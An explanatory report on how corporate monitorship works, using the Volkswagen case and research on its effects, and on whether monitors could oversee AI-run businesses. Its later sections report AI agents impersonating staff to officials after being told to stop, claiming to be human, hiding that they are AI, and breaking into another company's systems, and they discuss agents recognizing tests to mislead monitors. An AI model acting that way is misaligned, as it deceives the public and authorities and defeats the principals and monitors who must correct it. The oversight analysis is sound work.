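# Corporate Monitorship and AI-Run Organizations: What Transfers, What Fails and What Access Is Missing

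## What a corporate monitor does, and what would count as an AI-run organization

A corporate monitor is an independent outsider who checks whether a company reforms after serious misconduct and reports on its progress to the authorities. In the United States, a monitor is usually part of a settlement in a criminal case. Prosecutors hold back charges, and in return the company pays a penalty, promises to change how it works and gives the monitor access for a few years. The monitorship is that period and the terms that govern it. Courts, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state attorneys general also use monitors.

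Corporate monitorship is about thirty years old. In *Compliance Monitoring and State Attorney General Investigations* (2018), the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of the US states, dated the first recognized monitorship in a federal criminal settlement to 1995. It involved the utility Consolidated Edison, which a court had sentenced for disclosure failures after a steam-pipe explosion. Monitors became more common after the energy company Enron collapsed a few years later.

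Monitors developed their methods in companies run by people. Some organizations now leave pricing, purchasing and even hiring to AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools over many steps. Whether a monitor could do the same job there depends on what the job involves and what monitors assume while doing it.

### Who appoints, who pays, and why prosecutors settle

The company and the government choose the monitor together. In cases brought by the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, the company nominates three to five candidates and names its first choice. Prosecutors interview them all and recommend one to a standing committee. Galeotti (2025) set out this procedure as head of the division in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*. The Office of the Deputy Attorney General must also approve the choice, unless a court makes the appointment.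 State attorneys general have used a less formal process, proposing a name themselves and agreeing on it with the company during negotiations.

The company pays all the costs, but the monitor does not work for it. Craig Morford, then Acting Deputy Attorney General, made the monitor independent of both the company and the government in the founding guidance, *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008). The monitor is not the company's lawyer, so attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's talks with its lawyer out of court, does not cover what managers tell the monitor. The monitor normally sends written reports to both the company and the government, and may also speak to prosecutors alone. The company must certify that it will not hire the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends, because a monitor hoping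 for a job there might be lenient.

Morford wrote during a dispute over monitors' pay. Mondaq (2008), a legal news service, reported that a monitor's contract worth up to about $52 million to former Attorney General John Ashcroft had raised the suspicion that prosecutors were appointing friends and former colleagues. Ashcroft denied any conflict of interest.

The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the part of its manual on corporate cases, gives the official reasons for settling when a conviction is within reach. Almost every conviction of a company hurts people who had no part in the crime, among them employees, pensioners and customers, but dropping the case may let the company escape without consequences. A settlement agreement is a middle option, and it takes one of two forms. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file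 a formal charge in court but postpone prosecuting it. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge, and the parties keep the document between themselves. In both, the government can still prosecute a company that seriously breaks the terms. In a current example, described in Mondaq's *DOJ's First FCPA Deferred Prosecution Agreement Of 2026 Highlights Cartel-Linked Corruption Risks* (2026), the Scoular Company, a Nebraska agricultural business, agreed to pay more than $10 million and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement over bribes to Mexican officials.

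A settlement does not have to include a monitor, and prosecutors can also require one as part of a guilty plea. A monitor matters most when prosecutors doubt that the company will reform unwatched. The company pays for the monitor, who gives prosecutors an independent account of whether it reforms.

### The work cycle

A monitor's work begins with the mandate, the part of the agreement that sets what the monitor may examine and for how long. Morford wanted the mandate to be no broader than needed to address the risk of repeated misconduct, and he ruled out a new investigation of the past, but a monitor still has to understand how the misconduct happened. Bloom (2026) writes in *Building Trust From Day One*, a practitioner's guide, that this causes much of the friction with companies, which tend to explain their structure readily but resist questions about the old wrongdoing or about whistleblower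 complaints made since.

Next the monitor writes a work plan covering the lines of inquiry, the data the monitor will want, dates for site visits and draft reports, and when the company and the prosecutors can comment. Under Galeotti's rules, the monitor submits a budget for the whole monitorship with the first plan, the agreement caps hourly rates, and the Criminal Division must approve a cost estimate before each phase of review.

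A monitor begins fieldwork by collecting and reviewing documents on the company's business, customers, governance and compliance program (the staff and rules meant to keep the company within the law). The monitor then interviews people, often while visiting the company's markets. The compliance and legal departments usually help arrange the interviews, but Bloom wants monitors to deal with people well outside those departments, because compliance staff alone do not set a company's culture. A monitor who cannot get access to a file or a person should promptly alert the prosecutors.

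The manual's basic questions about a compliance program are whether the company designed it well, whether it applies the program in good faith and whether the program works in practice. Documents and interviews help mostly with the first two. They cannot establish that a control (a check within a procedure, such as a second signature on large payments) works, so monitors also run tests. They audit compliance, sometimes with an accounting firm on the team. In state cases, the parties have weighed the cost of mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, and of software that searches audio files from a company's marketing. Testing can require a large staff. After the 2012 settlement over mortgage abuses, Joseph Smith, formerly North Carolina's banking commissioner, hired "a small army of professionals," a phrase quoted by the attorneys general's association, to check five banks against more than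 300 standards.

The monitor puts the findings in a report. Smith filed his reports with the court and published them online, but many agreements keep reports confidential. If the monitor finds new misconduct, Morford's guidance favours reporting it directly to the government, bypassing the company, when it involves senior management, obstruction of justice, danger to public health or safety, other substantial harm, or a crime that investigators could still pursue covertly.

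The monitor's reports include recommendations, which the company may refuse. If it does, the company or the monitor should tell the government why, and prosecutors consider the refusal when they judge whether the company has kept the agreement. Galeotti added that a company is not resisting reform merely by explaining why a step is unnecessary, and he required the company, the monitor and the government to meet at least twice a year. In later reviews, the monitor follows up on the recommendations the company accepted. Prosecutors can extend the term if the company falls short or more misconduct comes to light, and can shorten it if the company improves faster than expected.

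At the end of a monitorship, the company's leaders must personally certify, under penalty of law, that they have put in place a compliance program reasonably designed to prevent a repeat of the misconduct. The government certifies the monitorship as complete only when it believes the company can manage without a monitor.

### When the Justice Department wants a monitor

Morford asked prosecutors to weigh the benefit a monitor may bring to the company and the public against the monitor's cost, including its effect on the company's operations. He thought a monitor might suit a company that lacked an effective compliance program, but might be unnecessary for one that had left the line of business in which the crime took place. Monitors were common ten years later. In 2018, JD Supra reported that Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, said about one in three corporate resolutions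 over the previous five years had included a monitor.

The manual's section on monitors dates from March 2023. Under it prosecutors start with no presumption for or against a monitor and consider ten factors, including whether the company reported itself, whether senior managers took part or looked away, and whether the company has tested its new controls. Galeotti's memorandum of 12 May 2025 leaves those factors in place but makes four considerations mandatory in Criminal Division cases:

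1. the risk of a repeat that would significantly affect US interests;
2. whether another regulator can supply enough oversight;
3. the quality of the compliance program and culture at the time of the settlement;
4. the maturity of the company's controls, and its ability to test and update them without help.

He also told prosecutors to ask what a monitor would add to the leaders' own certification. According to Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier?*, the department began reviewing existing monitorships.

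The current policy, which the Department of Justice released on 10 March 2026, goes further. It is the first corporate enforcement policy for the whole department and covers all corporate crime except antitrust. *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a department page last updated in July 2026, sets out three tracks. Prosecutors decline to charge a company that reports itself, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that cooperates and repairs the damage but does not qualify for this gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, a fine reduced by 50 to 75 percent and no monitor, unless the case is particularly grave. In all other cases prosecutors keep their discretion, and any agreement that imposes a monitor should explain why.

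Lawyers who follow the department see a continued retreat from monitors (Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026; Chemerinsky and McCarthy, *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits*, 2026). The number of monitorships had already fallen before the rules changed. By Bloom's count, the department's Fraud Section imposed five in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. A company whose AI agents broke federal law would therefore probably avoid a monitor if it cooperated and fixed the problems. A monitor would more likely come from the discretionary track, a court, or a state attorney general.

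### What the cycle relies on

Each step of this work assumes something about the company. The five main assumptions are that it has people who talk, it keeps records, someone can change its culture, time passes between its decisions, and someone fears sanctions. This list is an inference from the steps and has no official standing.

Interviews are useful only if some people know what went wrong and will say so, so prosecutors look at whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns. An informant, meaning anyone inside or near the organization who tells an outsider what the records do not show, may be the only way to learn of an unwritten instruction. Document review requires complete records that the company has not altered. Prosecutors ask whether a company preserves business messages on personal phones and outside messaging apps, because staff can move conversations there.

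Culture is the least tangible of the five. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that many of the worst corporate scandals grew out of cultures that made rule-breaking normal, so better procedures alone cannot fix them. The usual ways to change a culture, such as new leaders, different bonuses and discipline for those who took part in the misconduct, all act on people who remember what happened to a colleague.

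Monitorship needs time. Monitors review in phases, the three-way meetings may be six months apart, and companies get a reasonable period to adopt each recommendation. This pace makes sense if a company's conduct changes slowly enough that a finding made in spring is still accurate in autumn. Monitorship also depends on the fear of sanctions, which gives companies a reason to treat recommendations as more than advice. The company fears the charge that prosecutors have held back, and individuals fear losing their jobs and pay and, once they have signed a certification, going to prison.

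### What counts as an AI-run organization

Regardless of who owns it, an organization is AI-run if AI agents make most of its operating decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge, whom to hire and which supplier to drop. It may still employ people, as in a shop whose human assistants take instructions from an AI agent. A fully robotic warehouse is not AI-run if human managers make these decisions. The word "most" leaves some cases unclear, especially where a manager must approve each proposal an agent makes, but if the manager never refuses one, the agents are in practice making the decisions.

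*What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) describes a more radical kind of organization, with anonymous founders, assets on a blockchain and perhaps no legal entity. It points out that regulators assume they can identify the decision-makers, hold them to account and act within a jurisdiction, and that such an organization could defeat all three assumptions. A monitorship could not begin there, because someone has to sign the agreement and pay the monitor. The model can apply only where there is a legal entity with identifiable principals, the people or bodies entitled to direct it, such as owners or a board. Even then, a prosecutor might have to argue for extending corporate criminal liability to acts by software. A company answers for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit, sometimes even against express instructions, but courts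 developed that rule for human staff.

Three situations need separating, because a monitor would face different problems in each.

The first is a firm that agents operate. Andon Labs, a startup that studies autonomous businesses, has put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, according to Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*. Duet, who works on AI at the World Economic Forum, observes that agents by default lack the legal accountability and concern for reputation that restrain employees. If so, only the principals could fear sanctions.

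An AI developer that runs many agents internally is a different case. People still manage the company, and a monitor could interview them, but many agents may work in its research and testing with little human attention. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is an example of this case.

The last kind is the ordinary firm that uses some agents, for instance to answer customers or analyse data. People make most of its decisions, and a monitor can treat an agent much like any other system under the company's controls. Volkswagen, which came under a monitor after its diesel-emissions fraud, is the human-run case to compare the others with.

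None of these cases is a large AI-run firm under a monitor. The shops are small experiments, OpenAI has human executives, and Volkswagen's monitor dealt with a human workforce, so any conclusions about such a firm have to be extrapolated.

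## The Volkswagen monitorship, and what monitors achieve on average

Volkswagen came under a monitor because of emissions fraud. About 590,000 of its diesel vehicles sold in the United States had engine software that could tell an official emissions test from ordinary driving. The emissions controls worked during the test, but on the road the software disabled some of them, and the cars emitted more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Volkswagen admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017), a court-supervised civil settlement.

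Volkswagen accepted a fuller account in the criminal case, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Around 2006, supervisors in engine development realized that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new American limit and attract enough buyers, and Volkswagen cheated on the test instead. In August 2015, when the cheating was about to be exposed, a company lawyer warned engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and recommended that they check what they had. Several understood this as advice to delete files. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, and one supervisor asked his assistant to throw away a hard drive. The company later recovered many of the files and told prosecutors about the deletions.

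Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars. It agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal fine, three years of probation and a monitor. Given these offenses, the monitor would have good reason to verify the company's records.

### Two jobs for one monitor

According to *Independent monitor*, a page of Volkswagen's 2018 annual report, prosecutors chose Larry Thompson, a former Deputy Attorney General, and he took up the post in June 2017. He had two sets of duties over a three-year term. As monitor under the plea agreement, he assessed whether the company's ethics and compliance program could prevent another fraud and whether the management board was committed to it. As auditor under the consent decree, he checked whether Volkswagen was carrying out specific reforms.

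Many of the reforms on that list concerned who controls a test. Volkswagen had to separate the staff who test cars for certification from those who develop them, and implement a handbook of "Golden Rules" for writing and approving engine software. It also had to maintain a whistleblower system, train new employees in its code of conduct and ask staff about integrity in its annual survey.

Under the plea agreement, Thompson was to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk and consider, among other things, corporate culture, pay and employee incentives. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Veronica Root Martinez treats the case as a leading example of a monitorship that tried to change culture as well as procedures. She observes that most monitors are lawyers or former prosecutors, even when the failure was in engineering or finance. Thompson fits that pattern, although prosecutors had asked for candidates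 whose teams knew the car industry. In his announcement at the end of the monitorship, reprinted by the trade magazine Collision Repair, he described a team of specialists in fraud, environmental law and compliance.

### What Thompson could learn, and what Volkswagen withheld

Thompson could interview directors, officers and employees, and Volkswagen had to use its best efforts to give him access to former staff, suppliers and consultants. He could watch procedures at sample sites and use the company's own audits if he trusted their quality. He was to rely as far as possible on Volkswagen for material on the history of the fraud. The company had already interviewed hundreds of witnesses.

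Very little of what people told Thompson is public, because his reports as monitor were confidential. The plea agreement gives several reasons for the confidentiality, including that publication could discourage people from cooperating. The New York Times sued the Justice Department to obtain one of the reports, and Volkswagen joined the case, according to federal judge Failla's *Opinion and Order*. The German newspaper Bild am Sonntag obtained some findings from the first report, which Thompson had submitted in March 2018. According to Gardner Web's *U.S. Monitor Calls VW's Post-Scandal Reforms "Unsatisfactory"*, the newspaper reported Thompson's findings that Volkswagen had not held senior executives accountable and that its efforts had not produced a "true cultural change." If this account is accurate, Thompson had reached a judgement about the company's leaders that he could not have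 reached from any list of completed reforms.

The whistleblower system gave Thompson information from lower in the company. The consent decree required Volkswagen to employ trained staff to run it and to treat violations of US environmental law as serious violations in work on cars for the American market. Each year the company had to certify to the Justice Department a report tracking every alert about such violations. Thompson could then trace a complaint from the person who raised it to the company's response, which helps show, better than interviews alone, whether anything happens when an employee speaks up.

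Volkswagen added a question about its integrity campaign to the annual employee survey. It also added questions for teams working on US environmental compliance to the guides that managers used with the survey. It had to collect the answers centrally, respond to them and summarize the results for the Justice Department. A survey can reveal a department where people distrust their managers, but employees know that their employer is asking, so a rising score may reflect caution as much as improvement. Volkswagen had difficulty measuring its progress even with surveys. Federated Hermes, an investment manager that pressed the company to reform its culture, reports that the board member responsible for integrity could not name specific indicators of cultural change when she spoke to investors. Volkswagen also did not commission the outside culture review that Federated Hermes wanted.

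Volkswagen blacked out parts of documents, citing data protection and attorney-client privilege, which led to an open dispute with Thompson. He published his first report as auditor in August 2018, and *VW auditor* (DW, 2018) reported that he disagreed with some of these grounds. *US-Kontrolleur fordert höhere Transparenz von Volkswagen* (stol.it) quotes his demand that the company resolve the matter promptly in the next reporting period so that he could do his job effectively. Volkswagen promised to improve.

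Thompson could not order Volkswagen to hand over the files. Under the plea agreement, he and the company first had to try to settle such a dispute themselves. If they failed, Volkswagen had to describe in writing what it was withholding and on what legal basis, so Thompson knew roughly what he was missing. Prosecutors could then decide whether to ask for the files again.

The consent decree also required evidence that did not depend on what anyone at Volkswagen said or wrote. For three model years, the company had to measure emissions with portable equipment during real driving, covering a third of its certified vehicle groups each year. An independent tester had to do the same for two further groups, using its own methods on public roads and a car picked at random from normal production. Volkswagen had to publish the results. The fraud had worked because regulators relied on a laboratory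 test that the software could recognize, and these measurements showed what the cars emitted on the road.

### The pace of review

The plea agreement set a deadline for each stage. The table gives each deadline in days after Volkswagen hired the monitor, assuming each side used all its time and nobody obtained an extension.

| Stage | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| First work plan | 60 days from hiring | 60 |
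| Start of first review | 120 days from hiring | 120 |
| First report | 150 days from start of review | 270 |
| Company adopts recommendations | 150 days from report | 420 |
| Start of second review | 180 days from first report | 450 |
| Second report | 120 days from start of review | 570 |
| Company adopts recommendations | 120 days from report | 690 |
| Start of third review | 150 days from second report | 720 |
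| Third report | 120 days from start of review | 840 |
| Company adopts recommendations | 120 days from report | 960 |
| Monitor's final report | 60 days before the end | about 1,035 |
| Monitor's certification | 30 days before the end | about 1,065 |

Volkswagen could thus take 150 days to act on a recommendation in the first report, and the monitor's next written assessment could come 300 days after that report. The process took longer if Volkswagen objected to such a recommendation, for example as impractical or too expensive. It had 60 days to object and then 45 days to reach a compromise with Thompson, and it did not have to carry out a disputed recommendation until prosecutors had considered it.

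Thompson kept close to this timetable. He delivered the first report on 30 March 2018, nine to ten months after his appointment. His public audits were yearly. After any finding of noncompliance, Volkswagen had 60 days to give the Justice Department a plan to correct it or explain why it would not.

The slow timetable gave staff at such a large company time to learn new procedures and use them, which they had to do before the monitor could judge whether the procedures worked. In November 2018, with almost half of his term over, Thompson said that both the company and his team still had much to do before he could certify the compliance program, according to *Still a lot of work to do for VW after diesel scandal*.

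### Whose money and careers were at stake

Thompson had no power to fine anyone. His recommendations were influential because prosecutors could act against the company, and the company could discipline its staff.

Volkswagen had to pay the $2.8 billion fine within ten days of the judgment, before most of the monitorship took place. The remaining threat was that prosecutors would find the company had broken the plea agreement. They could do so at their sole discretion, for instance if Volkswagen gave them misleading information or neglected its compliance program. They could then prosecute the company for any federal crime they knew of and use its own admissions as evidence. They could also extend the agreement, and the monitorship with it, by up to a year. Federal sentencing guidelines gave the board some idea of what a harsher outcome might cost. The guideline range was $17.1 billion to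 $34.2 billion, before prosecutors took account of Volkswagen's cooperation and the about $11 billion it was paying to car owners and for environmental damage.

Individuals had personal reasons to take the monitor seriously. By the time of the plea, Volkswagen had dismissed six people who had taken part in the misconduct or failed to supervise those who did, suspended eight others and disciplined three more. The agreement did not protect any individual from prosecution, and it required the company to help investigators pursuing its current and former staff. Near the end of the term, the chief executive and the chief financial officer had to certify that Volkswagen had disclosed any evidence of new violations of the kinds the agreement covered, and a false certification would be a crime.

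A monitor's findings can lead to changes at the top of a company. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) notes that the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb lost its chief executive after its monitor uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original charge. Colleagues can learn from an executive's dismissal without a new written rule. According to press accounts, Volkswagen's first monitor's report made the related finding that the rest of the staff could doubt the reform was serious if senior people kept their positions.

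### How the monitorship ended

Volkswagen's *Independent monitor* page for 2019 records a 90-day extension of the monitorship, which moved its end from June to September 2020. By then Volkswagen had announced that the third and last audit found no new violations and that the company had met its obligations under the consent decree. Thompson also declared that Volkswagen had met its commitments under the plea agreement. The monitorship never covered Porsche, another Volkswagen subsidiary.

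In its closing announcement, Volkswagen listed a single code of conduct for its twelve brands, an expanded whistleblower system and the Together4Integrity program, which oversees compliance and cultural change across the group. Thompson called Volkswagen "a better organization today than it was three years ago," but added that it would need continued vigilance. Volkswagen reported in *Holistic integrity and compliance management system*, part of its 2020 annual report, that it had continued with measures based on his recommendations.

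This evidence is favourable, though much of it comes from the company or from the monitor's closing statements. The monitor certified how Volkswagen designed and implemented its program, but nobody can observe how the company would have behaved without him. Separating his effect from that of the fine, the new management or the public disgrace requires comparing many companies, some with monitors and some without.

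### Fewer violations, but only while the monitor is there

Gallo and colleagues made what they believe is the first such comparison. They collected 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between the Justice Department and publicly listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor, a little under a third. Foreign bribery was the most common offence and accounted for 27 of the 59 monitorships. Volkswagen is not included because it pleaded guilty and the researchers left out plea agreements.

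Monitors might have made no difference, because every company in the sample, with or without one, was under threat of prosecution, and many of the agreements already required companies to improve their compliance programs. A monitor who is a former prosecutor may also know little about the business. But an outsider with compliance experience is harder for managers to win over.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over comparable periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies with monitors went from ten violations a year before their agreements to seven afterwards, while companies without monitors went from ten to nine. The drop of three includes the effect of whatever led both groups to improve, such as the shock of the prosecution. Subtracting the other group's drop of one leaves a reduction of two, which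 the method attributes to the monitor. This is valid only if violations would have changed by the same amount in both groups without monitors. Nobody can test that directly, but Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference in violations between the groups before the agreements.

While a monitor was on site, companies committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than comparable companies without one. The count covered many areas of law, from accounting and antitrust to employment and the environment, and was not limited to repeats of the original offence. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

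Gallo and colleagues translate the percentages into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, from an average of 46 over the whole sample period. That looks too high, since the effect lasts only while the monitor stays. If the 46 violations were spread evenly over about twenty years, a company would commit around six during an average agreement of 30 months, and a monitor would prevent about one of them.

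#### Could something else explain the drop?

Prosecutors were more likely to assign monitors to companies with more serious offences and to those whose agreements required changes to the board. They were less likely to assign them to companies that had reported themselves or had more independent directors. To account for these differences, the researchers matched companies with and without monitors on their characteristics and the terms of their agreements. In another version of the analysis, they matched on the wording of the agreements. They also matched on a measure of integrity from before the agreement, in case monitors had gone to companies with worse cultures. The result held in each version, and a further calculation suggested that unmeasured differences between the groups were unlikely to account for much of it.

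The return of the violations after the monitor leaves is also evidence that the monitor reduced them. If they had stayed low, a new board or a change of business could have been the reason. A drop that starts and ends with the monitorship is harder to explain that way.

The researchers also tested whether regulators go easy on a company that already has a monitor. Among companies subject to inspection by the Environmental Protection Agency, they found no fall in inspections during monitorships. This makes leniency a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because environmental inspectors are only one group of regulators, and any count of violations leaves out those that nobody detects.

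#### The route through norms

To find out how monitors reduce violations, Gallo and colleagues studied ethics and compliance norms, the visible behavior that a group treats as normal. Norms are easier to change than privately held values. The researchers measured these norms from earnings calls, in which executives discuss the company's results with investors. They used only the unscripted part of each call, where executives have less chance to read prepared phrases, and analyzed it with a semisupervised machine-learning method, in which people supply some guidance and a program learns the rest from the text.

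On this measure, norms improved while the monitor was on site, but the improvement then disappeared, as did the fall in violations. When the researchers split the monitor's effect into a part that passed through norms and a part that did not, only the part through norms was statistically significant.

This fits the Justice Department's view that monitors work by improving ethics and compliance programs. But the measure relies on what executives say, and they may talk more about compliance when they know a monitor is present, whether or not anything has changed lower in the company. Gallo and colleagues write that the commitment they detect could be "real or purported." The monitor's presence might improve the talk and reduce violations separately, in which case the statistical split would make norms look like a cause of the reduction when they were only another effect of the monitor.

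Improvements in norms lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or stayed on site longer. This finding is in some tension with the Justice Department's current preference for fewer monitors and tighter budgets.

#### What monitors cost

Gallo and colleagues estimate, from several sources, that monitors cost their companies about 2 percent of net income. Companies with monitors also had a lasting decline in innovation, as measured by their patent filings and the stock market's reaction to new patents. Managers under close supervision may avoid risky projects. Gallo and colleagues suggest that this decline might explain why managers relax their commitment to compliance after the monitor leaves. They did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits, and their findings may not apply to private companies.

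### A modest benchmark

Human monitorship therefore sets a low standard for any version designed for AI-run organizations. On Gallo and colleagues' figures, monitors reduced companies' violations by at most a quarter, and the reduction disappeared once the monitor left. A monitor who reduced AI agents' violations by a quarter for three years would match that record, even if some agents concealed things and some transcripts went unread. Nobody expects human monitors to guarantee compliance, so it would be unfair to reject monitorship of AI-run organizations because it cannot.

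The comparison is limited, however, because a simple count of violations gives a minor workplace offence the same weight as a device installed in hundreds of thousands of cars to cheat emissions tests. If an organization runs many copies of one model, a single fault could cause the same violation wherever a copy is running. A monitor who removed a quarter of the minor violations but missed that fault would achieve little.

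It is also unclear how an AI version would achieve its quarter. Promotions and dismissals shape norms in a human company because colleagues notice them. An AI agent's behaviour comes from its model weights (the numbers set during training), its instructions and any memory stored from earlier work. Dismissing one agent does not affect the others' behaviour unless somebody records the event where they will read it or trains the model on it, and even then they have no careers to protect.

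A monitor could still influence an AI-run organization partly through its human principals, who can fear sanctions and rewrite an agent's instructions. Gallo and colleagues measured norms in the words of senior executives, so the influence they detected may operate largely on people at the top, a role the principals would fill. But principals would have to find instructions that produce the intended behaviour, rather than win over a workforce as Volkswagen's executives had to. A monitor would therefore spend less time on morale and more on checking whether a changed instruction had changed what the agents did.

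### Would a corrected model stay corrected?

An optimist could say that AI agents avoid the worst weakness of monitorships in human organizations, which is that violations return after the monitor leaves. They return because people forget their training, new staff arrive and managers tire of the expense. None of this happens to a model with fixed weights. Once a monitor has confirmed that a fault is repaired, the system should keep working the same way until someone alters it. One correction would also reach every copy of the model, while Volkswagen has had to keep training its employees.

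The argument is sound if the system stays exactly as it was when the monitor checked it, but organizations have strong reasons to change it. The model provider may also release a better version or withdraw the old one, and the organization may have no say in either. A new version has different weights, so a correction that worked on the old one may no longer work. On the Volkswagen timetable, up to 300 days could pass between two of the monitor's reports, so the second report could cover a different model from the first. The principals are under the same pressures as the managers whom Gallo and colleagues studied. If a safeguard reduces sales, they can delete the instruction for it as soon as the monitor has left, without having to persuade any staff to go along.

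An agent's memory can undo a correction even when its weights and instructions stay the same. An agent that keeps notes between tasks changes the information it will act on later. Suppose a purchasing agent has been told to get a second quotation for large orders, and it repeatedly records delays caused by waiting for one. Those notes could lead it to split large orders into small ones that need no second quotation. The agent's operator could also lose the record of the correction by erasing old notes to save space.

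Consistent behaviour may also be consistently bad. Volkswagen's engine software consistently passed the official test and exceeded the emissions limits on the road, as its designers intended. For years, regulators mistook the test results for evidence of how the cars performed on the road. An AI model that recognizes when someone is testing it could mislead a monitor in the same way, even if nobody designed it to. The consent decree addressed this problem in cars by having an independent tester drive a randomly chosen vehicle on public roads. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is to examine a random sample of their ordinary work, chosen without notice.

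## Shops run by AI agents: what a monitor could read

A random sample of an agent's ordinary work is only as good as the records it comes from. The best-documented businesses run by AI agents are Andon Labs' shop and café, and a group of office vending machines it helped run. Andon Labs set them up partly to find out how agents fail, so it has published a good deal about their mistakes.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

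Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, had to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and it runs the shop through email, a phone line, the card and security cameras.

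Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that some applicants got an offer after one call of five to fifteen minutes, and that Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only if applicants asked.

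Many of the agent's errors were harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. The shop has not made a profit. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report relaying Bloomberg, put the early loss at about $13,000.

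The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, is the episode of most interest to a monitor. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna formally recorded only six of these late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese digest of a report by The Decoder. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human, but acknowledged that "we had to remind her to act," in a post quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

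A monitor who read only the recommendation would think Luna had enforced its policy. The earlier messages show that Luna had forgotten the policy and that the owners prompted the decision. A monitor would therefore need the owners' messages to the agent, as well as the agent's output, to assess how the shop is run.

Thirteen days after the opening, a commenter on an internet forum asked for logs showing which decisions people had made and which Luna had made. Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turned to "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. The post contains no logs, so a monitor would treat it like a management presentation and use it to decide what to ask for next.

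Press accounts disagree on which model dismissed the worker. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. Both could be right about different dates, since the owners plan to keep moving Luna to newer models, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A monitor would need a dated list of these model changes to know whether an old finding still applied.

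### Mona's café in Stockholm

The café opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model. Andon Labs builds each of these businesses around a lead agent, with sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. Mona applied for permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired baristas. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

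Mona, an AI agent running a cafe in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

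Mona's dealings with public authorities were more serious. It emailed the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After it was told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that Mona also sent the police an application for outdoor seating with an invented sketch of a street it had never seen.

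A monitor's follow-up review is meant to find lapses like the second impersonation. The owners had spotted a problem and issued a correction, and a file containing only those two facts would look satisfactory. A monitor would have to read the agent's later emails to learn that the correction had failed.

Anyone in the café can see its revenue and bank balance in real time on a large screen, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Few human-run cafés disclose this much about their finances, but no one would have learned about the emails from these figures.

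### Project Vend

Project Vend began as a small shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and deal with customers on Slack. Willison notes in *Project Vend* that the agent was instructed to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

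Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods. It also lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. After reviewing the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

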